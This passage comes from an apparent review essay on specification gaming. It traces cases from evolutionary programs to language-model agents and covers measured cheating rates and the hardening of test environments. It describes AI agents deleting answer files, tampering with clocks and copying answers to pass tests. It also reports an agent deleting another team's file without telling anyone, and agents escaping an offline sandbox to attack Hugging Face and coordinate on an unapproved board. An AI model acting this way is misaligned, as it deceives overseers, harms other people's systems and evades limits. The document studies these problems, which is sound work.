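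The virtual machine executed all of this as Ray had designed it to. Parasitism was therefore allowed, although Ray had not foreseen it. He could have banned it by confining each program to its own code, but that would also have prevented most of the ecology he had hoped to see.

In Avida, another platform for self-copying programs, the ancestral organism had 50 instructions, but some populations unexpectedly evolved genomes about twice as long. The organisms copied themselves in a loop, one instruction at a time, until a check detected that they had reached the end. A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the check ran only after every two instructions. In a genome with an even number of instructions, such as 50, the check still ran right after the last one was copied. In a genome with an odd number, such as 51, the loop copied the last instruction and then the first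 one again before the check ran, so it continued until it had copied 102 instructions, which made two full copies of the genome.

The organisms that counted their steps along a nutrient trail also worked within exact rules. Counting was a valid solution to their task, though an organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would fail on a trail of a different length. If the researchers had wanted organisms that could follow any trail, we would have to attribute the same strategy to a scoring gap.

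The evidence is clearer in Babak Hodjat's multiplexer experiment. A multiplexer has several data inputs and an address, and outputs whichever data input the address selects. Hodjat used the problem to test a distributed computing platform, and the system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran a solution on every possible input, it was right every time.

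The solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. For illustration, take a multiplexer with one address bit and two data inputs, A and B. If the rules have to work in any order, it needs four of them:

- If the address is 0 and A is 1, output 1.
- If the address is 0 and A is 0, output 0.
- If the address is 1 and B is 1, output 1.
- If the address is 1 and B is 0, output 0.

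If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, three rules are enough. The two rules that output 1 come first, and a final rule, "output 0", covers all other cases. The solution would fail in an engine that evaluated rules in a different order, much as Thompson's circuit relied on one particular chip. But the experimenters had asked for a multiplexer that worked in their engine, and they had tested every case, so a faulty program or an incomplete test can't explain the surprise.

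Go's rules are equally exact, and AlphaGo's Move 37 was surprising but valid under them. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver as saying that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, while AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

### Software that people trusted

Most software has not been tested in every case, and long use does not reliably expose the remaining bugs. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert from pixels. The network exploited two bugs. In the first, which was already known, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but did not take away a life, so the network could repeat the trick until it reached the limit of 100,000 frames.

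The second bug was previously unknown. After the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game didn't advance to the next one. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected points by moving around, apparently without aim. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and restarted from zero several times. Lehman and colleagues add that even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug after decades of play.

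Failing to advance violates the game's own rules, so the Q\*bert case supports the frequency version if we count coding faults outside physics. It is also evidence against expecting mature software to contain little to exploit. People had played Q\*bert for decades, but they were presumably trying to reach the next level, whereas the algorithm kept whatever raised the score.

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares. It won many games by opening with one of these squares. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Storing every cell of a board a million squares wide and a million high takes a terabyte at one byte per cell.

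The move was legal, and the tournament applied its rules correctly. The fault was in programs written by other students, which the network's designers could not have repaired.

### Faults in the test

GenProg uses evolution to repair computer programs. A user supplies tests, and candidate repairs that pass more of them have more offspring. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no elements out of order.

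In other experiments, the score depended on how closely the output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. Clearly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores after one candidate deleted the answer files, which made the test give every candidate full marks. In another project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

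The computer carried out every instruction correctly in these cases. The table separates them from the faults in game programs.

| Strategy | Where the fault lay | A repair that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting points in Q\*bert after the first level | The game program | Make the game advance to the next level |
| Playing a very distant move in tic-tac-toe | The opponents' programs | Store only the occupied squares |
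| Returning an empty list | The test | Check that the output has the same numbers as the input |
| Deleting the answer files | The test and the file permissions | Protect the files, and fail a program if its answer file is missing |
| Sleeping forever | The time limit | Limit elapsed time as well as processor time |

Faulty tests are still common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines sets of real programming problems that developers use to train language models. It calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the known correct one. The audit used a model to write such patches, then ran each one, because a model asked to cheat sometimes solves the problem instead. Without this check, one of the audit's rates of hackable tasks would have been 28.6% instead of about 22%, because three of the 14 tasks behind the higher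 figure accepted only the correct fix.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure from a wider audit. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the test code. A second model, with human checks, confirmed successful cheating on 409 tasks (22%). On the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, it was 47 of 89 tasks. An agent in today's "robust software" would therefore have many flaws to exploit.

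### Language-model agents in eight settings

Developers turn language models into agents by giving them tools, such as a command line, and letting them work through a task in many steps. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want.

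In the data-entry setting, for example, the model has to summarise an article, but the file is empty. It has information that the automatic check only looks for an answer in the right format, so it can invent a summary. In the sales setting, it can't reach its quota without recording an invalid sale. Two programming settings, one easy and one hard, include a unit test that expects a wrong result. As a customer-service agent, the model can withhold a feedback link from angry customers, and as an email assistant it can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. The last two settings are multiple-choice questions that give a high score to a wrong answer or a harmful action.

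All the models gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are old by now, but the comparison of training methods may stay relevant for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the second gamed more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without programming and by 301% in those with it.

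Some of that increase probably reflects ability. The models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and an agent has to be able to work through a task before it can game it. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

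The team also tried two changes to the instructions. In the three settings with an impossible task, it gave the model a way to decline. This sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. In the data-entry setting alone, rates fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which gamed in 7% of runs. For the second change, the team told the model not to use the specific exploit. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the programming ones.

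Developers can forbid an exploit by name only if they have thought of it, so specific prohibitions should help least against surprising exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable flaws in programming tasks to measure whether warnings also prevent exploits they don't mention. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the systems that ran the test.

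### Same scenarios, different rates

Flaws in the environment do not fully explain how often agents cheat, since different agents cheat at very different rates in the same environment. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

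Sampling error can't plausibly explain the nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates, though the uncertainty for any one model is large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rate depends on whether an agent finds a usable flaw and whether it then uses it. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low score. Training is a better explanation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning instead. The two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

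The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated, without being asked to, in cybersecurity tests whose rules set explicit limits. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques and not only on ability.

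An agent's behaviour can also change while the model and the task stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

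A flaw in the environment still counts as a cause in a repair test, because repairing it would stop every agent from using it. The differences between models show that the flaw isn't a sufficient cause.

### Hardening an environment

Several teams have measured cheating before and after repairing an environment, which tests the reduction version directly. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) defines hardening as patching a test so that an agent can no longer earn full reward without doing what the instruction asks. In one of its examples, a task rewards fast programs, and an agent could tamper with the clock. Moving the clock out of the agent's reach would be a suitable repair.

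Thaman's benchmark consists of realistic tasks in data processing, log analysis and similar work, with shortcuts left in place. Simple hardening reduced the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks. One task was to extract certain records from a large log, which took about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model finished in two steps by copying precomputed answers from a file it found in the task folder. When Thaman removed access to the file, the same agent solved the task as intended. This is close to a proper repair test, because the change removed the shortcut but still allowed an ordinary solution.

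However, Thaman's classifier detects exploits by fixed rules and may miss strategies that nobody has seen before, which are the ones most likely to surprise a designer. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that sample is too small to rule out rare ones. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

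Zeng and colleagues tested how easily agents could still cheat after the tests were hardened. They first moved each test into a separate workspace that received only the agent's output. A weaker model then alternated between attacking the test and repairing it, with checks that honest solutions still passed. Finally, they told stronger models to cheat. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

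| Type of attempt | Original tasks | Separate workspace | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with a guide to published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with access to the test's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Hardening removed most of the opportunities to exploit the tasks for an agent that couldn't read the test, while barely affecting honest work. The guide to published exploits helped agents a great deal on the original tasks, but after the first repair, agents that followed it did worse than agents that searched for exploits themselves. Designers who check only for exploits they have read about would therefore overestimate how secure the repaired tasks are.

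Single repairs also left other exploits open. In one programming task, the separate workspace still accepted the agent's whole project folder, so an agent could replace the genuine checks with its own. The next repair accepted only the file the agent was supposed to change. Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks and made one repair for all of them, with the same checks on honest solutions. Agents that could read the test still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. Repeated attack and repair lowered this to 63.1%, a large improvement, but the test was still far from robust.

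These experiments tested finished models, whereas *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the grader during training, while the search was under way. A weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and a stronger one on 92%. The policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the policy trained with the stronger grader kept improving and ended at 0.316. Even with the stronger grader, between 15% and 28% of newly credited points were undeserved, though that share didn't grow during training.

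There is therefore good evidence that hardening reduces this kind of cheating, at least while designers keep looking for new exploits. It is less certain whether hardening also reduces surprise, because Thaman and Zeng both counted successful exploits, and someone who has planted a shortcut or told an agent to attack a test is unlikely to be surprised when the agent cheats.

### Permissions and other people's systems

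Sims's twitching swimmers had no effect outside their simulator, but software agents often have access to things other people use, and their exploits can look like finished work. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Faisal reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An error-free physics simulation would have made no difference, and a perfect scorer would have addressed only part of the problem,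 because the agents had also got past the limits on where they could go.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes a milder form that it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test by using information that the designers didn't mean to provide and that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. A programmer may legitimately look things up at work, so whether an agent is cheating when it does the same depends on what the test is for.

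User reports suggest the same thing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and sorts them with a language model. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, which needn't involve a flaw in a test. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports, unauthorised access in 6.6%, and tampering with tests in only 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably notice a deleted file more readily than a dishonest test result.

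The difference version fits this evidence well, but the change seems to come more from the environment than from language models. GenProg deleted answer files without knowing what a test was. Evolution could exploit the integrator when it ran in simulated water, and the files when it had access to a file system. Language models add the ability to read instructions and work out how a test operates before their first attempt. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, often one that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

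### From single runs to open-ended search

Most of these agents were already-trained policies working on a fixed task, usually for a few minutes or hours, rather than carrying out an open-ended search. They had also learned a great deal from human writing about how people solve problems and how they cheat. Their cheating rate per run is therefore of little use for estimating how many new strategies a long search would produce. Tierra and Avida come closer to open-ended search, but their programs ran in closed environments with no outside tests or files to exploit.

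A low rate of cheating per run can still matter in a search, because selection can favour the rare runs that cheat. If each trial has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating successfully, a search has an even chance of producing a cheat within about 86 trials and a 99.97% chance within 1,000. At 6.5%, the rate in Thaman's benchmark before hardening, an even chance takes only about ten trials. If the cheat scores higher than honest work and later candidates can inherit it, it can spread from a single success. Hardening that leaves even a few usable flaws would then mainly delay the first cheat, and preventing it would require closing them all. Real trials aren't independent, and the chance of cheating varies from task to task, so these numbers only illustrate how running a search differs from judging one agent.
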